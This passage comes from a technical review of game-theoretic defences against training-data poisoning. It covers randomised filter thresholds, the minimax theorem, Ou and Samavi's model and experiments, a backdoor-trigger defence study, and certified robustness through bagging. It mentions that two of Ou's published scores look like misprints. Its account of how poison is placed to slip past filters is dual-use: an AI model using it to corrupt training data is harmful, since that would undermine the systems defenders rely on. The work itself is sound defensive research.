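- against far poison: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p
- against near poison: 4p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 3p

The loss from far poison rises with p and the loss from near poison falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.4. The loss there is 5.8 whichever poison the attacker chooses. At p = 0.5 the attacker would choose far poison and cause a loss of 6.5, and at p = 0.3 they would choose near poison and cause a loss of 6.1.

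The 1.2-point improvement comes from discarding less clean data. Under the tight filter, the loss of 7 consists of 4 points of damage from near poison and 3 points of loss from discarded clean data. Under the mix, near poison still does 4 points of damage, and far poison does 10 points 40% of the time, which also averages 4, so the poison is as harmful as before. But the average loss from discarded clean data falls from 3 points to 1.8, because the defender uses the tight filter only 60% of the time. The tight filter is mainly there to deter far poison, and it does not have to run every time to do that.

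The same steps work for any numbers. Write D for the damage from far poison, d for the damage from near poison and g for the tight filter's clean-data cost. As long as g is less than D, the defender should play loose with probability d/D, the attacker should play far with probability g/D, and the value of the game is

d + (1 − d/D) · g

Each player's mix depends on the other player's payoffs. The defender's probabilities depend only on the damage figures, so a defender who misjudges the clean-data cost still plays the right mix of these two filters. Misjudging the damage is more serious because it leads to the wrong mix. If far poison really did 12 points of damage, using the loose filter 40% of the time would lose 6.6 points, while the correct mix, which uses it one third of the time, would lose 6.

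The formula also implies that mixing two thresholds saves the defender at most a quarter of D compared with the better fixed filter. It saves that much only when d and g are both half of D. In the example, the limit is 2.5 points.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a solution of this kind. Let L(a, j) again be the defender's loss when the attacker plays a and the defender uses filter j. If p is the defender's mix and q is the attacker's, then

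min over p of [ max over q of Σ q_a p_j L(a, j) ] = max over q of [ min over p of Σ q_a p_j L(a, j) ]

On the left, the defender announces a mix and the attacker responds, while on the right the attacker announces first. With fixed strategies the two sides can differ, as in the example, where they are 7 and 4. With mixed strategies both equal 5.8.

The defender can therefore publish the mix without increasing the average loss, provided that the draw stays hidden. An attacker who saw the draw before placing the poison would cause an average loss of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, which is higher than the loss under the best fixed filter.

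When a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the defender and attacker do not need to coordinate on one. As Korzhyk and colleagues note, equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, so a defender's strategy from one equilibrium and an attacker's from another still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

The theorem also leads to a practical method. The best mix is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

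minimise v, subject to Σ p_j L(a, j) ≤ v for every attack a, with the p_j non-negative and adding up to 1

The only inputs are the losses, which a defender can estimate by attacking a copy of the model.

### Ou and Samavi's model

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) applied this idea to a filter whose threshold can take any value. The filter scored examples by their distance to the class centre, and Ou later extended the analysis to any filter that removes examples that score above a threshold.

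In their game, the attacker has N poison examples and decides how many to place at each of several distances from the centre: n₁ at radius r₁, n₂ at radius r₂, and so on. The defender chooses a radius θ and removes everything farther out. They choose simultaneously, and the defender's loss is

U = Σ E(rᵢ, nᵢ) + Γ(θ), where the sum covers only the radii with rᵢ ≤ θ

Here E(r, n) is the damage done by n examples at radius r, and Γ(θ) is again the clean-data cost.

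Both players measure distance from the centre of the genuine data, which assumes that poison cannot move that centre. Ou and Samavi justify this by supposing that the defender estimates the centre robustly, for example with a median, and that poison makes up a small share of the data. The second condition is hard to reconcile with their own experiment, in which the attacker controls 20% of the training data. In the thesis, the defender computes the centre from a clean batch collected before the model goes into use, which is a better answer, at least for models that retrain on new data.

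### Why no single threshold is stable

Suppose first that the attacker knows the filter's threshold θ. The attacker then does best by putting all the poison right at the filter's boundary, as long as poison there still does harm. Ou and Samavi write T_a for the radius at which poison stops being harmful. If the filter is tighter than T_a, the attacker gains nothing from any placement.

Now suppose the defender knows that all the poison sits at radius r. Setting the filter just inside r removes all of it. This also discards genuine data, so below some radius T_d, tightening the filter further makes the defender worse off. If the poison lies inside T_d, the defender does best to stop filtering and accept the damage.

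These best responses chase each other. The attacker sits on the boundary, the defender moves the boundary slightly inwards, and the attacker follows. Once the poison is inside T_d, the defender opens the filter completely, and the attacker jumps back to the outer edge. The chase can only stop at a radius where both players lose their incentive at once, so a fixed equilibrium requires T_a = T_d. (T_d cannot be smaller than T_a, because a defender who tightens the filter beyond T_a throws away genuine data to remove harmless poison.)

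If poison at the boundary does any harm, the defender can remove all of it by tightening the filter very slightly, losing almost no genuine data. A threshold at which poison still does harm can therefore never be part of a fixed equilibrium. This argument assumes that the threshold can be adjusted continuously. When the defender has only a few settings, each step removes a significant amount of genuine data, and a fixed equilibrium is easier to find. In the two-by-two example, if the clean data removed by the tight filter were worth more than 10 points, the defender would leave the filter loose and lose 10.

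Ou and Samavi called the case T_a = T_d very uncommon. Ou's calculations in the thesis give some reason to doubt this, since they several times returned a single threshold as the best strategy. This happened on both data sets Ou tested for a filter that scores examples by their loss under a model trained on clean data. As Ou points out, a fixed equilibrium is good for the defender because the filter then makes poisoning pointless, with acceptable drawbacks.

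### The equilibrium condition

When no fixed threshold is stable, how should the defender spread the probability? Number the thresholds in the mix from the strictest, r₁, to the loosest, rₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of drawing rᵢ. Write Eᵢ for the damage from a poison example placed just inside rᵢ. That example survives if the defender draws rᵢ or anything looser, so its survival probability is

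Sᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ

Ou and Samavi prove by contradiction that the expected damage from poison, Sᵢ × Eᵢ, must be the same at every threshold in the best mix. If poison at one threshold, x, had a higher expected damage than poison at another, y, no sensible attacker would place anything at y. The defender could then loosen y a little and save genuine data without making y attractive enough to use, so the original mix was not the best one.

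The probabilities follow directly. Poison inside the strictest threshold always survives, so S₁ = 1 and the common value is E₁. This gives

Sᵢ = E₁/Eᵢ

pᵢ = E₁/Eᵢ − E₁/Eᵢ₊₁ for every threshold except the loosest, and pₙ = E₁/Eₙ

In the two-by-two example, E₁ = 4 and E₂ = 10. The loose filter gets probability 4/10 = 0.4 and the tight filter gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, as before.

The formula is more useful with more thresholds. Suppose the example also has a medium filter, which loses 1 point by removing clean data and stops far poison, and that medium poison, placed just inside this filter, does 6 points of damage. The survival probabilities must be 1 for near poison, 4/6 for medium poison and 4/10 for far poison. The defender therefore uses the tight filter with probability 0.33, the medium filter with 0.27 and the loose filter with 0.4. Poison does 4 points of expected damage wherever the attacker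 puts it, and the average clean-data loss is 1.27, for a total of 5.27. The best fixed filter still loses 7, so the random mix now reduces the loss by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 before the third threshold was added.

The defender still has to search for the set of thresholds that gives the lowest total loss, because the condition does not determine which thresholds belong in the mix. Any single threshold satisfies it trivially, and so does a mix of only medium and loose, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The defender loses 6.4 with that mix, because even its strictest threshold lets through poison that does 6 points of damage.

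### The algorithm

Ou and Samavi's algorithm does this search. Its inputs are estimates of the damage and clean-data cost at each threshold, the expected number of poison examples N, and the number of thresholds to use. It then repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set of thresholds.
2. Compute their probabilities from the equilibrium condition.
3. Compute the total loss, which is N × E₁ plus the average clean-data cost. The first term covers every sensible attack, because all placements at thresholds in the mix do the same expected damage.
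4. Shift the thresholds slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and go back to step 2.

The procedure should stop when the loss has almost stopped falling. But under the test printed in both the paper and the thesis, the loop continues while the new loss minus the old loss is less than a small positive number ε. That difference is negative while the loss is falling and near zero once it settles, so the loop would stop only if the loss rose by at least ε. The inequality appears to be reversed, and the test should compare the size of the change with ε. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the published runs evidently finished.

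The published mixes raise a more interesting question. For one data set of emails, Spambase, the paper reports a mix of two thresholds and a mix of three:

| Data removed by the filter | Probability, two thresholds | Probability, three thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| 9.4% | – | 33.3% |
| 15.7% | 48.8% | – |
| 16.3% | – | 33.4% |

If the first mix satisfies the equilibrium condition, poison just inside the 15.7% threshold does 51% as much damage as poison just inside the 5.8% threshold. If the second mix does, poison just inside the 16.3% threshold does only 33% as much. Both can be true only if the damage drops by about a third when the filter removes another 0.6% of the data. The estimated damage curve could be that steep, but the almost equal probabilities suggest that the search may not have applied the condition exactly.

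A defender can list, say, every threshold from 0% to 50% in steps of half a percentage point and solve the linear program, which also chooses the thresholds to include. Unlike the step-by-step search, the linear program cannot get stuck at a mix that is better than similar mixes but not the best overall. Ou and Samavi say that computing an exact equilibrium may be infeasible because the defender could use any number of thresholds, but this seems too pessimistic.

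### Does the damage really add up?

The model approximates the damage from poison by summing the damage at different radii, and it approximates the total damage by adding the harm from removing genuine data.

Ou's experiments give evidence against the first. On Spambase, a filter based on the data's main directions of variation hardly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, even when it removed most of the data. With poison present, accuracy fell sharply once the filter removed more than half of the data, because the surviving poison began to outnumber the genuine examples. The same poison therefore does more harm when the filter is stricter.

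The authors estimated damage from experiments with fixed filters, in which the poison always sat at the boundary of the filter in use. When the defender draws a looser filter, poison placed at a tighter filter's boundary competes with more genuine data and should do less harm than estimated. In the two-by-two example, suppose that near poison does 4 points of damage behind the tight filter but only 3 behind the loose one. The best mix then uses the loose filter with probability 0.36 and loses about 5.5 points. A defender who kept that probability at 0.4 would lose 5.8, slightly more than necessary but no more than the simple model predicted.

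The second sum matters more because an error in it can break the guarantee. Under the model, an attacker gains nothing by dividing the poison between near and far. But poison may have diminishing returns, so that half the examples do more than half the damage. Suppose half the poison does 7 points of damage when far and 3 when near, and one half in each place does 8 in total. Against the 40% mix, the divided attack then does 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 points of expected damage instead of 4, and the total loss rises to 6.8. The mix still beats the best fixed filter, but only slightly. A careful defender would also measure some divided attacks and add them to the linear program.

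The average loss also doesn't show how much outcomes vary. If both players use their equilibrium mixes in the two-by-two example, the defender loses 10 points 12% of the time, but with the tight filter the defender never loses more than 7. For a model that is retrained every week, the average is a reasonable guide because the defender plays the game repeatedly, a point Ou makes in favour of studying such models. A defender who trains a model once and uses it for years may well prefer the tight filter.

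### Does an equilibrium exist?

Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many choices, but a filter's radius can take infinitely many values. Some zero-sum games with infinitely many choices have no value. The standard extensions of the theorem require a continuous payoff, but here the payoff jumps because poison exactly at the boundary survives, while poison slightly outside it has no effect.

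Ou and Samavi therefore rely on Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999), an economics paper that gives conditions under which games with jumps in their payoffs still have equilibria. The condition that is difficult to verify here is payoff security, which requires, roughly, that each player can secure almost the same payoff even if the opponent's choice shifts slightly. The attacker can do this by moving the poison slightly inwards, and the defender by tightening the filter slightly. For the defender, this works only if slight tightening causes only a slight increase in the loss from removing clean data. With real data that loss changes in steps, since the filter removes whole examples, so Ou and Samavi replace it with a continuous approximation.

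The approximation is fairly harmless, but the proof has another gap. Ou and Samavi check payoff security for fixed strategies, whereas Reny's result requires it for mixed ones. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, gives an example in which payoff security holds for fixed strategies but not for mixed ones. The gap seems repairable, because Monteiro and Page, in *Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in metric games*, show that a stronger condition, uniform payoff security, guarantees payoff security for mixed strategies. It requires a single protective move that works whatever the opponent has chosen. Moving the poison slightly inwards and tightening the filter slightly both seem to qualify, because neither player needs to know the other's choice to make them.

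The question has little practical importance for a defender, because software sets thresholds in steps, and von Neumann's original theorem is enough when there are finitely many thresholds and poison examples.

### Earlier random thresholds, for detecting attacks

Researchers had already worked out much of this for a related problem, in which an attacker tries to evade a trained classifier. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, use the example of someone guessing passwords on a server. The defender investigates any user who makes more than a certain number of attempts per second. If that number is fixed and known, the attacker stays just below it. A low threshold catches more attackers but also flags people who have forgotten their passwords. These false alarms correspond to the harm done by discarding clean data in the poisoning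 problem.

The attacker earns a reward r(t) for an undetected attack of strength t and pays a penalty k if caught. Let D(t) be the probability that the defender's threshold lies below t. For the attacker to be indifferent between strengths, the expected payoff

(1 − D(t)) · r(t) − D(t) · k

must be the same at every strength in use. Without a penalty, this is survival probability times reward, which is the condition that Ou and Samavi derived five years later for poisoning. A poisoner whose examples the filter removes usually loses only the effort, so the simpler version is a natural starting point.

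The penalty lets the defender make every harmful attack unprofitable without blocking it every time, which isn't possible in Ou and Samavi's model. It also means the game is no longer zero-sum, so the minimax theorem does not apply directly. Publishing the mix then helps the defender. On detection curves from a real intrusion detection system, mixing reduced the defender's expected loss by 15% on average when the defender committed to the mix publicly, and by 9% when the two sides chose simultaneously.

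Lisý and colleagues also showed that in some games the defender needs infinitely many thresholds to reach the optimum. In their example, the penalty is 1 and the reward is 1 + t, so the defender can deter every attack by making D(t) at least (1 + t)/(2 + t). The lowest-cost way to do this is to spread part of the probability smoothly over the thresholds from 0 to ½. Any finite set has to use slightly stricter thresholds than necessary, and adding another always lowers the cost a little. But the improvements soon become small. If neither of the defender's two costs changes by more than Δ between neighbouring thresholds, the best mix on that grid is within 2Δ of the optimum. For costs that range from 0 to 1, about 120 thresholds are enough to keep the error below 5%.

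The defender should never use a threshold whose loss without a strategic attacker exceeds the worst-case loss of the best fixed threshold. In the two-by-two example, this excludes any filter whose loss on clean data is above 7.

### When mixing does not help

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, reach a less favourable conclusion about randomness. Their defender switches between two classifiers instead of two thresholds. Against a targeted attack, the best mix always uses each classifier half the time, however accurate each one is. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use only the more accurate one.

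The half-and-half result comes from the same kind of calculation as the 40% mix. Let Δ now be the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. An attacker who targets the first classifier always succeeds when the defender uses it, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the second. If the defender uses the first with probability p, this attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ. An attack on the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The two probabilities are equal at p = ½, where both are 1 − Δ/2. Two very accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so randomising between them offers little protection.

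Vorobeychik and Li's result on indiscriminate attacks probably doesn't count against random thresholds, even though a poisoner who wants to raise a model's overall error is indiscriminate. In their model, the chance that an attack works does not depend on which classifier the defender draws. With nested thresholds, the draw can spoil the attack, since far poison does 10 points of damage under one threshold and none under the other. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), uses learning to infer what attackers prefer, then separately optimises random decisions under the defender's operational limits.

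### What should the threshold measure?

All these models take the score as given and randomise the cut-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) instead lets the defender use any classification rule. The defender faces someone who may be an ordinary user or an attacker. Ordinary users behave at random, while an attacker picks the behaviour that brings the highest reward after allowing for the loss from being detected.

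With 20 possible behaviours there are more than a million rules for deciding which ones to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 21 of them, each of which flags every behaviour whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. The best strategy is a mix of these. If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, and detection costs the attacker c, then above the strictest threshold in the mix, the threshold at rᵢ gets probability

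(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c

with a possible exception for any probability left over for flagging nobody. The reason is again indifference. Moving up to a more rewarding attack must raise the expected cost of detection by as much as it raises the reward. The attacker, for their part, largely imitates ordinary users, but only among the most rewarding behaviours, and the frequency of attacks depends on the cost of false alarms. This matches the two-by-two game, where the clean-data cost determined how often the attacker used far poison. The game is not zero-sum, but it has the same best responses as one that is, because the cost of false alarms depends only on the defender's choice. A linear program can therefore solve it.

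The formula does not apply directly to poisoning, because Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. For example, the maker of a malicious app earns money before the app store removes it. They note that the model does not fit blocked spam, which earns the spammer nothing. Poison that a filter removes before training likewise gains the attacker nothing.

Their main idea does carry over, at least if the damage from separate poison examples adds up. Suppose the defender wants to limit the expected damage from any one poison example to c. An example x that would do damage E(x) may then survive with probability at most c/E(x), and removing it more often than this limit requires discards genuine data for no benefit. The right chance of removal therefore depends only on the potential damage, and a random threshold on potential damage can produce it. Distance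 from the class centre is a good score only insofar as it tracks damage. Two examples at the same distance can do very different amounts of damage, because one may lie in the direction that separates the classes and the other in a direction that the classifier ignores. Whatever probabilities it uses, a filter that treats them alike will be too lenient with the first or too strict with the second.

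## How much does a random threshold gain in experiments?

Ou and Samavi tested a random threshold on one data set with one filter, and Ou's thesis added a second data set and three more filters. In all six comparisons they report, the random threshold beat the best fixed threshold, by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but two of these results depend on inconsistent figures.

### How the tests worked

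The experiments used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, and half of the MNIST-1-7 images. The model was a linear support vector machine, and the attacker controlled 20% of the training data (644 emails or 1,300 images).

Each test had two stages. In the first, the defender tried a series of fixed thresholds, and the attacker placed all the poison just inside each one. Smooth curves fitted to the results gave estimates of the damage from poison and from removing clean data, and the algorithm described in the previous section used these estimates to compute a random mix of thresholds. In the second stage, the attacker responded by placing poison at the boundaries of the thresholds in the mix, where, in theory, it does the most harm.

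Ou ran the tests in two settings. In one, the defender has no clean data and must fit the filter to the poisoned training set. The score is the model's accuracy.

In the other, the defender starts with a clean set, about a fifth of the data, and fits the filter to that, so poison cannot shift it. The rest of the data then arrives with the poison mixed in. The score here includes Ou's deduction for lost genuine data:

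score = accuracy − 0.2 × (percentage of genuine new data removed)

### Results without a clean starting set

Both comparisons in this setting used Spambase. The principal-component filter fits an ellipsoid to each class, so it allows points to lie farther from the center in directions where genuine data vary more.

| Filter | Best fixed threshold | Accuracy | Thresholds in the mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
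| Distance | 20% | 84.8% | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 86.1% |
| Principal-component | 10% | 88.3% | 3.0%, 15.4%, 28.4%, 40.8% | 88.8% |

Ou and Samavi tried mixes of up to five thresholds for the distance filter. A mix of two reached 85.6%, and using more than three made little difference.

The two mixes seem to gain in different ways. The distance mix removes about 10.5% of the data on average, roughly half as much as the best fixed filter, so it keeps more genuine data, as in the two-by-two game. The principal-component mix removes about 15.7% on average, more than the 10% that the fixed filter removes. Because this filter does little harm to accuracy when there is no attack, the mix can occasionally use a very strict threshold to discourage distant poison, and it uses its 40.8% threshold 12% of the time.

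These are small differences on a test set of 1,381 emails. The gain of 1.3 points is about 18 emails, and the gain of 0.5 points is about seven, which could easily be chance. Ou repeated the fixed-threshold tests of the principal-component filter ten times and reported medians, but gave no measure of spread for the mixes.

### Results with a clean starting set

The next table gives the four comparisons in the other setting. The last column recalculates each score from the accuracy and the percentage removed.

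| Filter and data | Strategy | Accuracy | Genuine data removed | Printed score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Spambase | Mix | 82.7 | 0.89% | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| | Fixed, 10% | 83.5 | 8.7% | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Distance, MNIST-1-7 | Mix | 92.8 | 10.6% | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| | Fixed, 0% | 91.5 | 0.02% | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Principal-component, Spambase | Mix | 87.3 | 5.0% | 86.3 | 86.3 |
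| | Fixed, 10% | 88.8 | 8.7% | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| Principal-component, MNIST-1-7 | Mix | 98.9 | 14.6% | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| | Fixed, 10% | 99.5 | 19.9% | 95.5 | 95.5 |

(The thresholds are percentages of the clean starting set. A 10% filter can therefore remove more or less than 10% of the new data.)

In three of the four comparisons, the model was less accurate under the mix than under the best fixed filter. The mix had a higher combined score because it kept more genuine data. For the distance filter on Spambase, for example, the mix lowered accuracy by 0.8 points but kept another 7.8% of the genuine data, which is worth 1.6 points at Ou's rate.

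The result therefore depends on that rate. If the rate were 0.1 points per 1% of data instead of 0.2, the fixed filter would match or slightly beat the mix in all three cases. This does not prove that a fixed filter would be best at the lower rate, because the algorithm would produce a different mix. But a defender who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer these three mixes.

The distance filter on Spambase also shows that a mix can do little when the filter is weak. The mix uses a 0.05% threshold, which filters almost nothing, 86.6% of the time. Under the equilibrium condition, poison just inside the mix's strictest threshold, 8.1%, therefore still does about 87% as much damage as poison just inside the loosest. Tightening the filter further did not help, because the clean starting set was small and the surviving poison then made up a larger share of the training data.

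On MNIST-1-7, the distance filter protected the model's accuracy only at thresholds of about 50% or more, where it also removed more than half the genuine new data. Steinhardt and colleagues had found that a filter with clean centres was effective on the same images. Ou attributes the difference to their assumption that the filter removes no genuine data. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Steinhardt and colleagues' filter also included the slab test, which Ou's lacked.

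### Two scores that do not add up

Six of the eight printed scores match the formula, allowing for rounding, but two do not. For the distance filter on MNIST-1-7, the mix should score 92.8 − 0.2 × 10.6 = 90.7, not 91.8. For the principal-component filter on Spambase, the fixed threshold should score 88.8 − 0.2 × 8.7 = 87.1, not 86.2. In each case, the correction would turn a narrow win for the mix into a loss of 0.8 points.

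The mistake may instead be in the percentages of data removed, and the printed scores could be right. In the first case, the mix uses no filter 83.8% of the time, a 26.5% threshold 7.4% of the time and a 30.7% threshold 8.8% of the time. That should remove about 4.7% of the data on average and give a score of 91.9, close to the printed one. For the printed 10.6% to be correct, the two strict filters would have to remove an average of about 65% of the genuine data, more than twice their nominal rates.

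The accuracy in that row looks right. Suppose the model is about 99% accurate without poison, as in other tests on these images. Poison then lowers accuracy by 7.5 points when there is no filter. If it gets past the filter 83.8% of the time, the average drop is 6.3 points, which leaves 92.7%, almost exactly the printed figure.

In the second case, the suspicious 8.7% is identical to the figure for the fixed distance filter on Spambase, which suggests a copying error. A figure of 13% would produce the printed score and be closer to Ou's description of the principal-component filter as losing around 15–20% of genuine data at thresholds of 10–20%.

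So misprints are the more likely explanation in both cases, though only the original data could show whether that is right. Even if the printed scores are correct, these two wins are by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### When a single threshold was best

The loss filter here used a model trained on the clean starting set, and its best strategy on both data sets was a single threshold, a loss of 1. At that threshold, the attack did almost no damage, and the filter removed only 9% of the genuine emails and 0.6% of the genuine images.

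The value is probably 1 because misclassified examples have a hinge loss of at least 1, so this filter removes exactly the examples that the clean model misclassifies. An attacker is then limited to examples that the clean model classifies correctly, and these can do little harm.

Mixing is useless here because the two-threshold formula gives the loose filter a probability of d/D, which is zero when poison that passes the tight filter does no damage (d = 0). If the tight filter is worth using at all, the defender should therefore use it every time, which is the fixed equilibrium that Ou and Samavi called very uncommon.

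Ou's score may understate the harm of rejecting every example the current model gets wrong, because these include the examples from which the model could learn most. If spammers change their style, genuine examples of the new spam will look like poison. The score deducts a flat 0.2 points, as if these examples were no more valuable than any others.

A single threshold was also best for the principal-component filter on MNIST-1-7 without a clean set. At a threshold of about 30%, the attacker's gain became insignificant while the filter did little harm to the model. On Spambase, the attacker's gain never became insignificant with the same filter, and a random mix of thresholds did better. Whether randomness helps therefore depends on the data as well as the filter.

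### When no threshold worked

Curie, a filter proposed by other researchers, clusters similar examples and looks for examples whose labels differ from those around them. It scores each example by its average squared distance from the rest of its cluster, with a penalty for every member that has a different label.

This worked on MNIST-1-7, where ones and sevens form separate clusters and a fixed threshold of 10% was best. On Spambase, most of the spam and legitimate mail fell into one cluster, so genuine emails received the penalty too. Thresholds up to 30% did not prevent a large loss of accuracy, most of which occurred on the first day of the attack. A threshold of 40% stopped the attack but removed 88% of the genuine new emails, a loss of 17.6 points on Ou's score.

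Ou did not compute a mix for Curie on Spambase, and the two-threshold formula suggests that randomising between no filter and the 40% filter would gain nothing. The poison again has no effect under the 40% filter, so d is zero. The defender should always use this filter if an undefended attack causes a loss of more than 17.6 points, and never use it if the loss is smaller.

Even these results overstate how well Curie works, because Ou assumed an attacker whose poison stays close to existing clusters. Poison that forms its own cluster can pass the filter at any threshold. Ou concludes that a defender has to find a filter suited to the data before choosing how strict to make it.

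### Does the gain come from randomness?

The comparisons may overstate the benefit of randomness. Every best fixed threshold that Ou reports as a percentage is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the fixed filters were tried only in steps of ten, while the mixes could use any threshold. For the principal-component filter on MNIST-1-7 with a clean starting set, the mix consists of thresholds at 1.3%, 2.5% and 3.4%, while the best fixed threshold is 10%. A fixed threshold of 2.5% might have scored as well as the mix, in which case the half-point gain would come from choosing the threshold more finely, not from randomness. A fair test would compare the mix with each of its thresholds used alone.

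The attack on the mix may also have been weaker than possible, because Ou and Samavi assumed that every division of the poison among the mix's boundaries does equal damage. If that assumption is wrong, the reported accuracy is not the worst case. They also left open whether the same damage and cost curves would hold for other data sets.

Both data sets are small and have only two classes, and a linear model responds to poison in a fairly simple way. A neural network can learn its own features, so an example's distance from a class centre may be a much weaker guide to the harm it will do. One indication comes from *Witches' Brew* (2020), which tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 against a targeted attack that changes images only slightly. When the filter discarded 500 images, 248 of them were poison, compared with about 200 for random removal. When it discarded 1,000, 467 were poison, compared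 with 400. Since the filter did little better than random removal, randomising its threshold can hardly help.

### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments or tested a random filter threshold on any neural network, including language models. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites Ou and Samavi's game as a model of a single round of data collection, but it compares its own adaptive thresholds with fixed thresholds and with no filter, not with a random threshold.

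The closest test on a neural network concerns a different defence. *Strategic safeguarding* (Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, a form of poisoning that makes a model misclassify any input carrying a hidden pattern, called a trigger. The defender tries to subtract the trigger from each input when the model is in use, rather than filtering the training set, and chooses how strongly to subtract it. Kallas and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for each combination of training-time choices they considered. They used the measured outcomes as payoffs, rather than points on a fitted curve, and solved the game by linear programming.

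Some of the equilibria were mixed. When half the training images in the target class carried a wave-like trigger, the defender used a weak setting 72% of the time and the strongest setting 27% of the time. The attack then succeeded about 11% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 96%. When only 5% of the class carried the trigger, the defender always used the strongest setting. That reduced accuracy to 81%, below the 90% the defender required, so the defender would not have deployed the model. Like Ou, Kallas and colleagues found that the equilibrium strategy for the same defence can be mixed in one situation and fixed in another.

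Another simulation does randomise a threshold for discarding data, but it doesn't train a model on the data. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) considers a defender who combines measurements from many sensors, some of them corrupted. At equilibrium, the defender randomises between thresholds just strict enough to catch the corrupted measurements and a looser one that keeps large but genuine measurements. The resulting error probability was 1.8% in one set-up and 11% in a different one with 20 sensors.

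Random thresholds also appear in robust statistics, for a different reason. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores each example by how strongly it pulls the model's parameters in the direction where such pulls vary most. It then draws a threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score, removes every example at or above it, and retrains. An example with half the highest score therefore has a 50% chance of removal. *Sever* repeats these steps until the scores are no longer unusually large.

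*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that a filter of this kind cannot avoid removing some genuine data, but can be designed to remove more outliers than genuine points. The random draw serves that purpose rather than keeping an attacker guessing. With a uniform draw, each example's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so the filter removes more outliers than genuine points on average whenever the outliers account for most of the total score. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to prove that, if the genuine data are not too spread out, the error from poison does not grow with the number of features.

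In its spam experiments, Sever dropped the random draw and removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples. With 1% poison in the Enron data, its error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters tested and 3% without poison. The gap of at least 6 points between Sever and the other filters came from a better score function and is several times the largest gain Ou and Samavi obtained by randomising a threshold.

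## Can randomness elsewhere in training protect better than a random threshold?

A random threshold hides one number from the attacker. A defender can also hide which examples a model will train on. With random subsampling, the defender trains only on a small part of the training pool, drawn at random. The attacker may know every example in the pool, the learning algorithm and the size of the subsample, but has to place the poison before the draw.

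Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 examples in a pool are poison, and the defender draws a subsample of 500 with replacement. Each draw misses the poison with probability 0.999, so all 500 miss it with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. This probability does not depend on what the poison looks like, so it is the same even for poison that no filter can tell from genuine data, like that of Draganov and colleagues.

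### Voting over many subsamples

A defender who trains only one model this way still has a 39% chance of training on poison. The usual remedy is bagging, in which the defender draws many subsamples, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

In the example, about 39% of the models see at least one poison example. At worst, all of them would otherwise have voted for the winning label and now vote for the runner-up. The winner's lead then shrinks by twice that share, or about 79 percentage points. A vote of 90% to 10% is therefore safe, while a vote of 85% to 15% may not be. If the pool has n examples, of which the attacker controls m, and each subsample has k draws, a prediction is safe when

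lead > 2 × [1 − (1 − m/n)^k]

The lead can change by no more than this in either direction, so a defender who has only the poisoned pool can still check the condition. Jia, Cao and Gong published a guarantee of this kind in 2021. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) derives it as a special case of a more general method and shows that a defender who knows only the vote shares cannot guarantee more.

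The lead in a vote can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the guarantee fails once half the subsamples contain poison. With 500 draws from 10,000 examples, the guarantee can cover at most 13 poison examples. With 100 draws it can cover 69, but models that train on 100 examples are less accurate and disagree more often, which shrinks the lead. Each model also misses the genuine data left out of its subsample, just as a model trained on filtered data misses the genuine data that the filter removes.

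The condition also assumes that a single poison example gives the attacker complete control of any model trained on it. Unlike Ou and Samavi's method, it therefore doesn't require the defender to estimate how much damage poison does, but the guarantee is pessimistic.

### Do the draws have to stay secret?

If the defender could train on every possible subsample, the vote would depend only on the pool, and there would be no draws to hide. Real defenders train a limited number of models, so the particular draws matter. In the example, each entry in the pool appears in about 4.9% of subsamples on average, but some appear more often by chance. An attacker who knew the draws for 1,000 models in advance could replace the ten most frequently drawn entries and, by a rough estimate, reach more than half of the models instead of 39%. With 10,000 models, the entries are drawn at more even rates, and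 the same attack reaches about 44%. The draws should therefore stay secret until the poison is in place, but secrecy matters less as the number of models grows.

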